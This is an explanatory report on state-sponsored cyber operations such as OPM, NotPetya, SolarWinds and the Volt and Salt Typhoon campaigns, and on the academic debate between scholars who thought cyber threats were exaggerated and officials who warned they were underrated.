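# State cyber operations that skeptics underestimated, from NotPetya and SolarWinds to the Typhoon campaigns

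## What state cyber operations are and what the dispute was about

A state cyber operation is an intrusion into computer networks that a government carries out or directs to spy, cause disruption or prepare for either. The Congressional Research Service's survey *Cybersecurity* (2025) lists 44 such campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024. The US government blames most of them on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

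From about 2011 a group of scholars, the skeptics, argued that talk of this danger exaggerated it beyond what the available evidence supported, a problem they called threat inflation. The warners, mostly officials and analysts, held that the danger was serious and underrated. These labels don't imply that either group was right.

People who say the skeptics misjudged cyber operations often cite six cases. Spies copied files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's personnel records, and hackers took data from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The NotPetya program wiped computers in Ukraine and far beyond it. Spies tampered with a product of the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, broke into American infrastructure operators, and Salt Typhoon, also linked to China, broke into telephone companies.

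### Spying, sabotage and preparing for sabotage

Cyber espionage means secretly copying information from networks without damaging them. In the OPM theft, for example, intruders took background files on more than 21.5 million people, including details of their mental health, drug use and debts, according to a summary of the congressional inquiry by the news site Krebs on Security (2016).

Cyber sabotage means damaging, wiping or disabling systems through their networks. *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (Poznansky, 2021) cites Iran's 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

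Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in order to disrupt it later, for example in a war. US agencies believe Volt Typhoon was doing this. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the American cyber defence agency CISA and its partners, describes intruders who entered water, energy, transport and communications organisations, collected fresh passwords over several years and otherwise did very little.

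All of these purposes can start from the same foothold. Someone with an administrator's password can read files, delete them, or keep the access for years before using it. The Cyber Threat Framework, which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2017) developed to describe intrusions, lists the same early steps for every purpose, such as studying the victim and establishing a lasting presence. The intruder's choice to extract data, deny access, alter systems or destroy them comes afterwards. A defender who catches an intruder early therefore cannot be sure from the observed activity what the intruder wanted.

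SolarWinds shows how hard it can be to classify an intrusion. Poznansky calls it espionage because no evidence emerged that the Russians had altered or destroyed data, but adds that they might have used the access for other purposes if they hadn't been caught. In the OPM case, a source in US intelligence asked Krebs on Security whether people who could steal clearance files undetected could also have granted clearances to their own recruits. The site had heard no good answer by September 2016. An intruder's purpose can remain unclear for years. In 2018 the US government accused Russia of entering energy, nuclear, water, aviation and other networks. Many people feared that Russia would use that access when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it apparently had not done so by February 2025 (Lonergan and Poznansky, *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, 2025).

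Observers infer an intruder's purpose mainly from which targets it chooses and what it leaves alone. A small water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort, so a long intrusion there suggests a purpose other than spying. These inferences can become more certain as more victims are found. In May 2023, Microsoft had only medium confidence that Volt Typhoon was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). Nine months later, US agencies had high confidence that the group was pre-positioning for disruption across several sectors.

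### How an intrusion unfolds

Krebs on Security published a detailed timeline of the OPM case, taken from the House committee's report. On 7 May 2014 an intruder posing as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that ran background checks, logged in with the contractor's credentials, then installed malware and a back door. OPM's staff were already watching another intruder, whom they had known about since March. On 27 May they removed the first intruder in an operation they called the "Big Bang", and believed the network was clean. The KeyPoint impostor remained, and copied the background files in July and August, 4.2 million personnel records in December, and fingerprints starting in late March 2015. OPM found the first sign of this intruder on 15 April 2015.

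State hackers often break in by fairly ordinary means. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, a February 2020 speech announcing charges, the then US attorney general said the Equifax intruders came in through a flaw in the website where consumers dispute their credit records. They spent weeks exploring and stealing logins before they took the data. Salt Typhoon's hackers succeeded with publicly known flaws in routers and firewalls. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from the American signals intelligence agency and services in a dozen other countries, reports no use of previously unknown flaws. The SolarWinds spies used a less direct method called supply-chain compromise, which means reaching victims by tampering with a product or service they already trust.

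Once inside, the intruder needs more privileges than the first stolen account gives. According to CISA, Volt Typhoon usually reached the server that manages every account on a Windows network and copied its database of usernames and scrambled passwords. The hackers probably unscrambled the passwords on their own machines, where the victim would not detect it. They could then log in as legitimate staff.

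Living off the land, which means moving through a network with its own legitimate tools and accounts, also helped the hackers stay hidden because it leaves little malware to find. Volt Typhoon's hackers deleted selected logs and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours. Salt Typhoon's hackers changed router settings so that they could return at will, and some of their methods made their activity appear in the logs as local traffic.

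A spy's last step is to copy files out of the network, and a saboteur who only wants to wipe office computers can act as soon as the malware has spread. To interfere with machinery, an attacker must also move from the office network into operational technology, the separate systems that run pumps, valves and switches. In one confirmed case, Volt Typhoon had reached one such control system and was in a position to move to a second.

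### How investigators blame a state

Attribution means identifying who was behind an intrusion. Investigators compare the methods, the malware and the servers that controlled it with earlier cases, ask who would want the victim's data, and check the result against other intelligence. They then assign a level of confidence. Under the Congressional Research Service's definitions, high confidence means investigators see no viable alternative culprit, moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible, and low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

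The Congressional Research Service also ranks the sources of such claims. A conviction in court carries the most authority, followed by an indictment and an official statement. Findings by security companies rank lower because the companies usually cannot see classified intelligence, and press reports citing unnamed officials rank lower still.

The six cases fall at different points on that scale. US prosecutors have indicted four Chinese military officers over Equifax and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. An indictment lays out evidence that no defence lawyer has yet tested. The blame for SolarWinds and both Typhoon campaigns rests on formal statements by government agencies. In the Salt Typhoon advisory, the agencies tied the activity to three named Chinese companies that serve China's military and intelligence services, so the definition of a state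 cyber operation has to include operations that a government directs through others.

The OPM breach has the weakest public attribution. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) attributes it only to a "foreign adversary". Federal News Network reported that the committee's staff thought two known hacking groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, were the likely culprits, based on the malware and on procedures that resembled those in earlier hacks. Barr, in the Equifax speech, simply counted OPM among China's thefts. The Congressional Research Service leaves OPM off its list.

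China denies these accusations. Its foreign ministry responded to the Equifax charges by insisting that China "never engages" in cybertheft, according to DW's *US charges 4 Chinese military 'hackers'* (2020). In August 2026, Chinese experts were still dismissing American accusations about Salt Typhoon as lacking technical evidence, according to Chen's *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The denials matter little to the dispute between skeptics and warners, who mostly accept the attributions but disagree about what the operations achieved.

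### The names and the dates

"Typhoon" is Microsoft's label for hacking groups from China. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new way of naming security threats* explains that in April 2023 the company began naming hacking groups after weather. Blizzard stands for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea, and an adjective such as "Volt" or "Salt" distinguishes groups from the same country. A group keeps a temporary name until Microsoft has high confidence about its origin. Two Typhoon groups come from the same country but may have nothing else in common, although Lonergan and Poznansky complain that American policymakers treat Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as interchangeable.

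Other companies use different names, so Volt Typhoon is also called Vanguard Panda, Bronze Silhouette and Voltzite. These names are not exact synonyms, because each company defines a group by the intrusions it sees. For this reason, the Salt Typhoon advisory does not adopt any company's name, and notes that the issuing agencies' picture of the activity only partly overlaps with the companies'.

| Case | State blamed | Began | Became public | Type |
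|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | China | First traces 2012; main theft from July 2014 | Mid-2015 | Espionage |
| Equifax | China | 2017 | Summer 2017 | Espionage |
| NotPetya | Russia | June 2017 | June 2017 | Sabotage |
| SolarWinds | Russia | In or before 2020 | December 2020 | Espionage, by supply-chain compromise |
| Volt Typhoon | China | 2019 or earlier | May 2023 | Pre-positioning (inferred) |
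| Salt Typhoon | China | 2019 or earlier | Autumn 2024 | Espionage |

Several of the starting dates are only those of the earliest known traces. The first traces of the intruders at OPM date from 2012, and the agency kept such poor logs that investigators will never know everything the intruders took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Bamber and Shelley date Volt Typhoon's campaign from mid-2021, but US agencies reported in early 2024 that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. For Salt Typhoon, an FBI official quoted in ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* said the campaign began in 2019 or earlier, while the joint advisory goes back only to 2021. The dates may differ because the group's boundaries are unclear.

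Not all the cases have ended. In October 2026, researchers described a relay network of constantly changing hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had used to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*).

The gap between the two date columns matters for judging old arguments. NotPetya's victims knew within hours that something was wrong, but Salt Typhoon operated for about five years before the public heard of it. Anyone tallying state operations in, say, 2013 or 2020, whether a skeptic or someone warning of the threat, would have counted most of the conspicuous ones and missed many of the hidden ones.

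### Four claims that the debate ran together

In a television interview in December 2024, Mike Waltz, soon to be the US national security adviser, described foreign hackers who steal American data, spy on Americans, and plant "cyber time bombs" in water systems, grids and ports. Lonergan and Poznansky quote the remark as an example of how officials talk. It combines several claims, and each could be true or false regardless of the others.

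The catastrophe claim is that cyber war will kill people or cripple a country on the scale of an ordinary war. Only damage on that scale would support it, and the theft of a database, however large, is not that kind of damage.

The coercion claim is that a government can use hacking to force another government to change course. The effect of the hacking is hard to isolate. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, temporarily disabled many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran later negotiated over its nuclear programme, and Poznansky asks whether the worm helped bring about the talks or whether they happened in spite of it. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, whose argument Poznansky summarises, think this question is misplaced because a long series of small gains can shift the balance between states without coercion.

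The access claim is that states can get into important networks at scale and take or hold what they want there. It is the easiest of the four claims to check because an intrusion either happened or did not, although the evidence may not appear until years later.

The final claim, about payoff, is that the thief benefits from the theft. This depends on absorption, the work of turning stolen information into a working product, a decision or an advantage. Outsiders can rarely observe that work. Joshua Rovner, a scholar who sees cyberspace mainly as a contest between intelligence services, doubts that consistent measures of success are conceivable, because leaders decide privately whether what they have learned is useful.

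The skeptics were most confident in denying that cyber operations would cause catastrophes or coerce governments. Warnings that states will steal AI assets, meaning AI developers' model weights, training methods, code, data and chip designs, depend on whether states can get access to those assets and benefit from them. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. A thief has to get into the developer's network, bring the files out unnoticed and then do something worthwhile with them. None of that requires causing a blackout or making a government give in to threats, so a skeptic could have been entirely right about cyber war without settling whether states will steal AI assets.

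## The skeptics' case that cyber threats were exaggerated

In June 2011 Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, told the US Senate that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyber attack", and he repeated the comparison in 2012 as defence secretary. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) quotes the 2011 line as an example of the view it disputes. The skeptics who answered such warnings mostly studied war and international politics. They accepted that hackers could break into important networks, but doubted that this would achieve what governments usually want from force.

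### Can a cyberattack be an act of war?

Thomas Rid, who taught war studies at King's College London, argued in a 2011 article and a 2013 book, both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, that no cyberattack had ever amounted to war. He held that an act of war must be violent or capable of violence, must be instrumental, with the attacker using force to impose something on an enemy, and must serve a political purpose. None of the well-known incidents he examined met all three tests, and most failed on violence. In 2013 he wrote that no attack triggered by computer code had yet killed or hurt anyone. A Royal Air Force officer who reviewed the book called this the basis of the whole argument.

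Rid expected cyber violence to stay rare because code, unlike a bomb, carries no explosive of its own, as Rid (2013) explained in *More Attacks, Less Violence*, a reply to his critics. Code cannot injure a human body directly, so an attacker who wants to hurt people has to take over a machine that already holds enough energy to do it and make that machine misbehave. This is much harder than corrupting software, because damaging machinery takes specialised work tailored to the target.

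Rid therefore sorted politically motivated hacking into three much older activities: sabotage, espionage and subversion, which means undermining people's trust in an authority. He thought hacking made all three less violent. For example, a government that can stop a factory's machines remotely does not have to send anyone with explosives.

Hacking can still be harmful. Rid expected more attacks, and his publisher's summary describes non-violent confrontation as the "real challenge of cyberspace". He also did not think sabotage had to be violent, and in his reply he quoted an American union leader who in 1913 defined it as temporarily disabling machinery while sparing life and property. A program that wiped a company's computers would easily fit Rid's view of sabotage, however much it cost the company. His thesis about war fails only if somebody uses code to do violence for a political end,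 so it is hard to disprove, but it doesn't address most of what worried people who warned about cyber threats.

### What would the attacker gain?

Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, saw this weakness. He wrote that if hacking ever did what armies do, it would hardly matter whether scholars called it war, so he asked whether it could.

He thought people warning of cyberwar inferred what attackers would do from what they could do. A driver waiting at a crossing could easily kill the pedestrians in front of the car, but people cross anyway because they know the driver has nothing to gain. The United States could probably conquer Canada but doesn't. Since almost anyone can hurt others, that ability is little help in predicting who will attack whom, and a prediction of cyberwar has to identify a motive as well as a vulnerability.

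Governments use force either to conquer, by seizing territory or resources, or to coerce an enemy by hurting or threatening it. Hackers cannot occupy anything. They might shut down a power grid or close airports, but Gartzke expected people to repair most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply. Conceding would not recover what the victim lost in the meantime, so those losses give it little reason to concede.

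Gartzke used a hypothetical version of Pearl Harbor to show why temporary damage is a poor basis for a surprise attack. If the Japanese aircraft had carried bombs that only disabled American ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks, Japan would still have brought total war on itself and would barely have delayed the American response. Such a raid would have made sense only as the opening of an invasion of the American mainland, which Japan never seriously planned. Gartzke thought a foreign government considering a large cyberattack on the United States would face much the same choice.

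An attacker could also threaten a cyberattack without carrying it out, but the victim may think the threat is a bluff, and proving otherwise would help the victim find and fix the vulnerability. Gartzke called such cyber capabilities "use and lose" and contrasted them with stealth aircraft, which the United States could reveal in the 1990s with almost no loss of advantage because countermeasures were slow to arrive. Anonymity protects a hacker from retaliation, but it also weakens threats, because a victim who doesn't know who is attacking has nobody to give in to.

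If this argument is right, hacking mainly supplements conventional force and favours states that can follow up with soldiers. Gartzke's clearest example was Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, which combined cyberattacks with tanks, and he thought the tanks had done more. He therefore made what he called an unfashionable prediction, that cyberwar should appeal most to strong states facing weaker ones. On this view, the United States would be about as safe from a decisive cyberattack as it was from a conventional one.

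Gartzke wrote that there would be no cyber Pearl Harbor, except possibly when a foreign power had decided that it could stand up to the American military. His argument is therefore about hacking on its own, and it does not rule out cyberattacks by a rival that is preparing for a conventional war. He said he would be surprised if such a country did not also attack its enemy's defences through the internet.

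Gartzke's most vulnerable premise is that victims would recover quickly. He asserted this without measuring how long recoveries take or what they cost. He also focused on attacks that one government aims at another to gain something, and said little about damage to bystanders.

Gartzke thought people warning of cyber threats had their strongest case in espionage, which he called "by far the most compelling scenario" for the internet to change political conflict. A spy could now work from home, beyond the reach of the victim's police, although computer records might make the spying easier to detect. But someone would still have to find the important facts among many trivial ones, and a government that acted on what it learned might reveal that it knew the secret. He concluded that even successful cyber espionage did not promise much of a transformation. He spent only a few pages on it, and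 someone else made the detailed skeptical argument about theft.

### Why stolen secrets might be worth little

In May 2015, Jon Lindsay, then a research scientist at Gartzke's university, condensed his main article on China, *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), into a policy brief, *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015). The brief opens with claims he thought inflated. Tom Donilon, the US national security adviser, had said in 2013 that Chinese intrusions threatened American companies' competitive advantage. A member of Congress, whom Lindsay does not name, had asserted that China had "laced the U.S. infrastructure with logic bombs", hidden code that does damage when triggered.

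Lindsay wrote that there was strong evidence of aggressive Chinese espionage against Western interests, especially against companies and campaigning organisations that were less able than governments to defend themselves. His doubts were about what happened after the theft.

In *From Exploitation to Innovation* (2015), Lindsay and Cheung divided the thief's work into acquiring data, absorbing it, and applying it to beat competitors. Absorption, in their account, takes a network of government bodies and industrial firms. Some of the value can be lost at each step, so a large theft may produce very little in the end.

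Some stolen data goes to waste because there is so much of it. Lindsay wrote of China trying to make sense of petabytes of stolen data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and a file can't help anyone until a person who understands it finds it. Bureaucracy causes more waste. Lindsay described the Chinese party-state as fragmented and notoriously competitive, which made it hard to coordinate the military, the police and the regulators. He also listed compartmented organisations among the main obstacles to absorbing stolen technology, since the people who steal a design may work far from the engineers who could use it.

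The know-how needed to use a design is even harder to steal. Lindsay's best evidence was that China struggled to gain a competitive advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally. A company that cannot make good use of technology it acquired openly should find stolen files no easier to use. Lindsay expected the difficulty to be greatest with the most sophisticated products, such as advanced fighter aircraft, where the United States dominated. In *Article Review 38*, an assessment of Lindsay's article, Pu (2015) wrote that imitation could even deepen China's dependence on foreign technology and would not make it a leader in advanced technology.

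Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, criticized Lindsay for neglecting civilian networks. But in *Response to Jon Lindsay*, Brenner (2015) agreed with him that a thief needs know-how as well as a recipe, noting that China had plenty of American and Russian jet engines to study and still could not produce one.

Jet engines suit Lindsay's argument, however, because so much of the difficulty lies in manufacturing them. The argument is much weaker for information that is useful as soon as someone reads it, such as a personnel file that describes an official's debts.

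### Why China might hold back

Lindsay's other main reason for calm was that the United States and China needed each other. Both profited from a connected world economy, so both had strong incentives to limit their hacking, preserve those connections and avoid damaging punishment. *Will China and America Clash in Cyberspace?* (2015), an essay he wrote with Tai Ming Cheung and Derek Reveron for the National Interest, similarly argues that both countries had far more to gain than to lose from depending on each other digitally.

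Lindsay still expected plenty of what he called friction, all of it below the level of violence. He drew on the stability-instability paradox from nuclear strategy, which holds that when two rivals both fear a major war, they may feel freer to provoke each other in minor ways. He even saw constant friction as mildly good news, a sign that the states responsible had no incentive to do real harm.

Lindsay's theory therefore predicts a steady stream of Chinese intrusions, and only a severe attack would plainly contradict it. The restraint also depends on both sides continuing to value the relationship. Pu, who largely agreed with Lindsay, noted that cyber problems could grow if relations soured in other areas. Lindsay himself saw some danger in a crisis. A failed pre-emptive cyberattack could reveal hostile intent and provoke a response with conventional weapons, and a government that feared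 losing its cyberweapons might be tempted to use them early.

He also saw "little evidence of skill or subtlety" in the Chinese military's hacking, although Chinese strategists described cyberspace as a decisive domain of war. Attacking physical infrastructure takes careful testing, painstaking planning and good intelligence, and even experienced American operators found that hard. The Chinese military was rigidly hierarchical and had never used complex information systems in a war. He argued that it would also become easier to hack as it modelled itself on the networked American forces.

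This judgement rested on visible evidence, and skilful intruders leave less of it. Lindsay also did not rule out a dangerous Chinese capability. According to Brenner, the longer article says that China's ability to attack the American power grid "cannot be discounted".

Lindsay forecast in the brief that the United States was unlikely to suffer either a "digital Pearl Harbor" or "death by a thousand cuts" through industrial espionage. He thought a political backlash was the greater danger to American competitiveness, because China was already moving to shut companies such as IBM and Microsoft out of its market. He published the brief in May 2015, before the theft at OPM became public.

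### What the early incident counts showed

Rid, Gartzke and Lindsay argued mainly from definitions, incentives and institutions, while the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted incidents. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), they looked for publicly known cyber operations between 126 pairs of states with an active rivalry. Only 20 pairs had any. Across the eleven years they found 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes.

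Valeriano and Maness also rated severity on a five-step scale, from minimal damage to a dramatic effect on a whole country. Most incidents were mild, and most disputes were between states in the same region, although the internet would have let them attack anyone. They concluded that states were showing restraint. Many governments had rivals they might have hacked, but either left them alone or did them only limited harm.

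Unlike most of the warnings, the study counted the cases where nothing happened, which is necessary for judging how rare severe attacks are. But it could include only incidents that had become public by then. Its data are therefore good evidence that severe attacks were rare up to 2011, but they don't reliably show how much states were stealing.

### Who gains from alarm?

Some skeptics thought money explained why so many officials and companies would overstate cyber threats. Reports of commercial hacking had grown since 2010, and Brenner recounts that Lindsay wondered whether security companies were publicising intrusions to create demand for their services. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), by Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" of agencies and contractors who would win budgets and work if the public was frightened. It compared warnings about cyber threats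 to the official claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, which ordinary citizens had also been unable to check.

Gartzke cites a reported American pledge to spend $30 billion on cyber security by 2015, and argues that every dollar spent on defence is unavailable for schools, roads or paying down debt. In his view, only very rich or very fearful populations pay for protection against the most exotic dangers.

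The skeptics' point about motives is a good reason to ask for evidence, particularly when an agency keeps its evidence classified. But it cannot show that a particular warning was false, because those who benefit from warnings have the same motive to issue them whether or not the threat is real.

### Skeptical statements that events could test

Most of these writers hedged with words like "unlikely" and gave no deadline or probability, so one contrary case would weaken such a forecast but not strictly refute it. The statements below are the most specific. Some are judgements about the record at the time, which later discoveries could overturn.

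1. 2011, Rid: cyber war, in the sense of a potentially lethal, instrumental and political act of force carried out through malicious code, is unlikely to occur in the future.
2. 2013, Rid: sabotage carried out remotely through computers is highly unlikely to escalate into bloodshed or street violence.
3. 2013, Gartzke: people will quickly repair most of the damage from a cyberattack that shuts down power, airports or communications, and at fairly modest cost.
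4. 2013, Gartzke: there will be no cyber Pearl Harbor, except possibly if a foreign power decides it can stand up to conventional American military power.
5. 2013, Gartzke: it would be surprising if a country set on attacking another did not also hack its defences, and even more surprising if it successfully used hacking in place of conventional force.
6. 2014, Valeriano and Maness: states with active rivalries seldom use cyber operations against each other, and the operations they do use are limited in severity.
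7. Winter 2014/15, Lindsay in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*: China's ability to absorb stolen data is questionable, especially for the most competitive products.
8. May 2015, Lindsay: there is little evidence of skill or subtlety in China's military cyber operations.
9. May 2015, Lindsay: the United States and China both have strong incentives to moderate the intensity of their hacking.
10. May 2015, Lindsay: the United States is unlikely to suffer a digital Pearl Harbor through cyber warfare.
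11. May 2015, Lindsay: the United States is unlikely to suffer death by a thousand cuts through industrial espionage.

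## The warners' case that the danger was being missed

At a US Senate commerce committee hearing on cybersecurity on 23 February 2010, Mike McConnell testified that the country would not reduce the risk and was therefore "going to have a catastrophic event" (Lefkow 2010, *US would lose cyberwar*). McConnell had been George W. Bush's director of national intelligence and was by then working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. James Lewis (2010), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the same committee that people kept talking about cyber war when they should be talking about espionage and crime.

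McConnell predicted a disaster, while Lewis described thefts that he said were already happening every day. A decade without a disaster would therefore count against McConnell's warning but not Lewis's.

### Predictions of catastrophe

In *Seizing Opportunity While Managing Risk in the Digital Age*, the written version of his Senate testimony, McConnell said that if the United States were in a cyberwar that day, it would lose. He thought it was the most vulnerable country because it depended most on networks, and that some attacks "could destroy the global financial system". Five days later, in his Washington Post article *How To Win The Cyber-War We're Losing* (2010), he dropped the condition and wrote that the United States was fighting a cyber-war and losing it. That was true only if spying and crime count as war, because nothing like the attack he had described to the senators was under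 way.

The only time limit on McConnell's forecast comes from *former intel chief predicts 'devastating' cyber attack* (2010), a Federal Times report of the hearing. It says he expected the attack "within the next few years", but the phrase is the reporter's, not a quotation from McConnell.

Richard Clarke had more authority than most warners because he had alerted the Bush administration to al-Qaeda before September 2001. *Cyber War* (2010), which he wrote with Robert Knake, imagines a fifteen-minute attack in which blackouts hit more than a hundred American cities, trains derail, pipelines explode and banks lose their data, according to a summary on the website Energy Skeptic. In a radio interview about the book, Fresh Air's *Richard Clarke On The Growing 'Cyberwar' Threat* (2010), he said only that cyber war "could" do such things. When the interviewer remarked that nothing like it had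 happened, he answered that nuclear weapons had never crippled the country either. He later acknowledged that the two differed, because Hiroshima, Nagasaki and many test explosions had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, while nobody had yet seen a big, destructive cyber war.

Clarke came closest to giving a probability when he discussed North Korea. He thought the odds that it would launch a cyberattack were "actually pretty high" because it had little stake in the world economy and few networks that others could attack in return. He sounded more like Lindsay on China, and saw a lot of truth in the argument that it would not attack American banks in which it had invested.

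The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Book Review*, complained that much of Clarke and Knake's book was unproven speculation and that they did not say so. He also thought that hyping the threat had brought money to McConnell and power to the general in charge of the new Cyber Command. But he supported most of the book's proposals, including regulation to protect the power grid.

Panetta had used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" many times before he gave the fullest version of the warning on 11 October 2012, according to Garamone (2012) in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*. Panetta (2012) defined the phrase in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* as an attack that would destroy property, kill people and paralyse the nation. In his worst case, an enemy would strike several kinds of infrastructure at once and also attack the country physically. This scenario overlaps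 considerably with the one exception Gartzke allowed.

Panetta said that attackers could derail trains, contaminate water or shut down the grid across large parts of the country, but he gave no date or probability. He wanted Congress to pass a stalled cybersecurity bill. Years without such an attack cannot refute his claim that one could happen, though they do weigh against the urgency he conveyed by calling the present "a pre-9/11 moment".

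In the same speech, Panetta said that intruders were targeting the control systems of chemical, electricity and water plants, and that in specific instances they had got in. He named no plant or country, but an investigator with the right access could have checked the claim.

### Warnings of access and slow loss

Lewis argued that China and Russia had no interest in disrupting Wall Street because there was too much to steal there. He thought a state able to launch a crippling strike would probably do so only as part of a larger armed conflict, such as one over Taiwan. Gartzke took a similar view three years later. Lewis worried more about such a strike, because foreign states had reportedly already scouted the power grid in preparation for a conflict. He did not think companies could keep out foreign intelligence services or armies, and told the senators that nobody expects airlines to defend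 the country's airspace against enemy fighter planes.

He also testified that espionage had cost the United States more than at any time since the 1940s. Scott Borg, an economist who ran a research institute on the costs of cyberattacks, told the hearing that the theft of business information did more economic damage than any other kind of attack. Both men admitted that the losses were hard to see or measure, so the senators had to rely on the witnesses' word about their size.

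Clarke made such claims as well as predicting disaster. He told WNYC Studios in 2010 that China had likely penetrated every major American corporation, every research laboratory and most government agencies. On Fresh Air he said that governments and criminals were constantly trying to hide trapdoors in hardware and software, at the factory and after the sale. In 2008 the Bush administration had listed this among its twelve main cybersecurity concerns.

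On 20 November 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, told a House committee that China and "one or two" other countries could shut down the electric grid in parts of the United States. *NSA director* (Dilanian, 2014) reports that the possibility was well known, but that the country's top cyber official had never publicly confirmed it before. Rogers was describing limited shutdowns rather than a national collapse. CNN's *The U.S. government thinks China could take down the power grid* (2014) quotes him on the ability to shut down "very segmented, very tailored parts" of the infrastructure.

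As evidence, Rogers said the United States had found malware from China and elsewhere on systems that affect Americans' daily lives, and that intruders had entered infrastructure networks to learn how they were put together (Zengerle, 2014, *NSA chief warns Chinese cyber attacks could shut U.S. infrastructure*). This partly answers Gartzke's point that ability alone predicts little, because mapping a power company's network takes effort and suggests at least an interest in using the access, though it does not show a decision to attack. Rogers then went further and said it was "only a matter of when, not if" something dramatic would happen (The Washington Times, 2014), but he set no deadline.

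### Brenner's reply to Lindsay

Joel Brenner, who once led American counterintelligence, answered Lindsay in the journal *International Security*. Their exchange, Brenner and Lindsay (2015), *Debating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, appeared in July 2015, soon after the OPM theft became public. Brenner granted that the American military was much better at hacking than China's, but he objected that Lindsay had looked almost entirely at armed forces and then drawn conclusions that also covered power companies and banks.

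Lindsay had relied partly on another scholar's confidence in Western antivirus and network security programs. Brenner called the idea that these programs stopped sophisticated attackers "nonsense". Antivirus programs catch only some of the malware their designers already know about, and about 160,000 new pieces were appearing each day. He also noted that the Pentagon, despite a shrinking budget, was spending huge sums on its own power grids because it could not rely on the civilian grid in a crisis. That spending is stronger evidence than a speech because it shows the Pentagon was acting on its belief.

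Companies also had little ability to deter attackers. An army or intelligence service can retaliate against a hacker, but the law forbids companies to do so, for reasons Brenner thought were mostly good. A company often cannot even tell who attacked it. Investigators have to identify the device that launched and controlled the intrusion, then the person at the keyboard, and then the organisation that person works for. Brenner wrote that even the National Security Agency did not always get past identifying the device. He accepted that corporate defences had improved since 2010, but attackers had improved too, so companies were no safer.

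Brenner thought the public heard of too few break-ins, whereas Lindsay suspected security firms of publicising them for profit. A company that admits to an intrusion risks lawsuits, attention from regulators, and damage to its reputation and share price. Nearly every private-sector lawyer and consultant Brenner knew in the field believed that published information understated the problem. These lawyers and consultants also earn money from the problem, so their opinion is not independent evidence, but companies' reasons for staying silent are convincing. If Brenner was right, incident counts like Valeriano and Maness's were low partly because victims kept quiet.

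Brenner's most original argument was that an exposed network can limit a government's choices before anyone attacks it. In 2014, when Russia and the West were at odds over Ukraine, intruders whom he described as Russian broke into Chase Bank. Nobody could tell President Obama whether the break-in was an implied threat from Vladimir Putin. Brenner asked whether a president deciding how to respond to Russia could ignore the risk that one of his options would bring down a major American bank.

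On this argument, a state can gain influence from a break-in that damages nothing. The argument also challenges Gartzke's view that anonymity undermines a threat, because here not knowing who was responsible made the president's decision harder. But Brenner offered no evidence that Obama changed any decision, and he allowed that the intruders might have had some other purpose. US prosecutors later charged a criminal group over the break-in. A government that cannot tell criminals from a foreign power may hold back for no reason, but that does not mean the foreign power has used hacking to coerce it.

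Brenner conceded that a theft often yields no profit or market share because the thief lacks the know-how to use what was stolen, and gave the example of jet engines that China could not copy. He thought this was uncontroversial. Insurers knew it, and it was largely why companies could not insure their intellectual property against theft. He also called some estimates of the losses hyperbolic and admitted that nobody had measured them persuasively.

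But some stolen information is easy to use, so victims could still have reason to worry. China had no difficulty using stolen data from oil and gas exploration or from materials testing, Brenner wrote, and intruders had profited from stealing companies' negotiating strategies. A buyer who knows the seller's lowest price can use it at the next meeting without help from engineers.

The evidence for these examples is weaker than the reasoning. Brenner says only that companies could testify to the theft of negotiating strategies but won't. His solar-power example, in which thieves absorbed the technology and entered Western markets, rests on an American indictment from May 2014. An indictment can set out evidence of a theft, but it does not show how much the stolen files, as opposed to other factors, helped Chinese manufacturers sell so many panels.

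Brenner ended closer to Lindsay than the argument would suggest. Both expected constant friction below the level of violence, and Brenner agreed that mutual vulnerability was producing some restraint. But he worried that China or Russia could still exploit the weaknesses in a crisis, and that a growing number of lesser powers had less reason to hold back.

### Were scholars looking for the wrong thing?

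In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013), Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations at Oxford, accused security scholars of "theoretical stagnation" and of clinging to old ideas about what counts as a serious threat. He argued that they judged hacking by whether it resembled war and so missed the growing range of harm between war and peace. He later called this middle state "unpeace".

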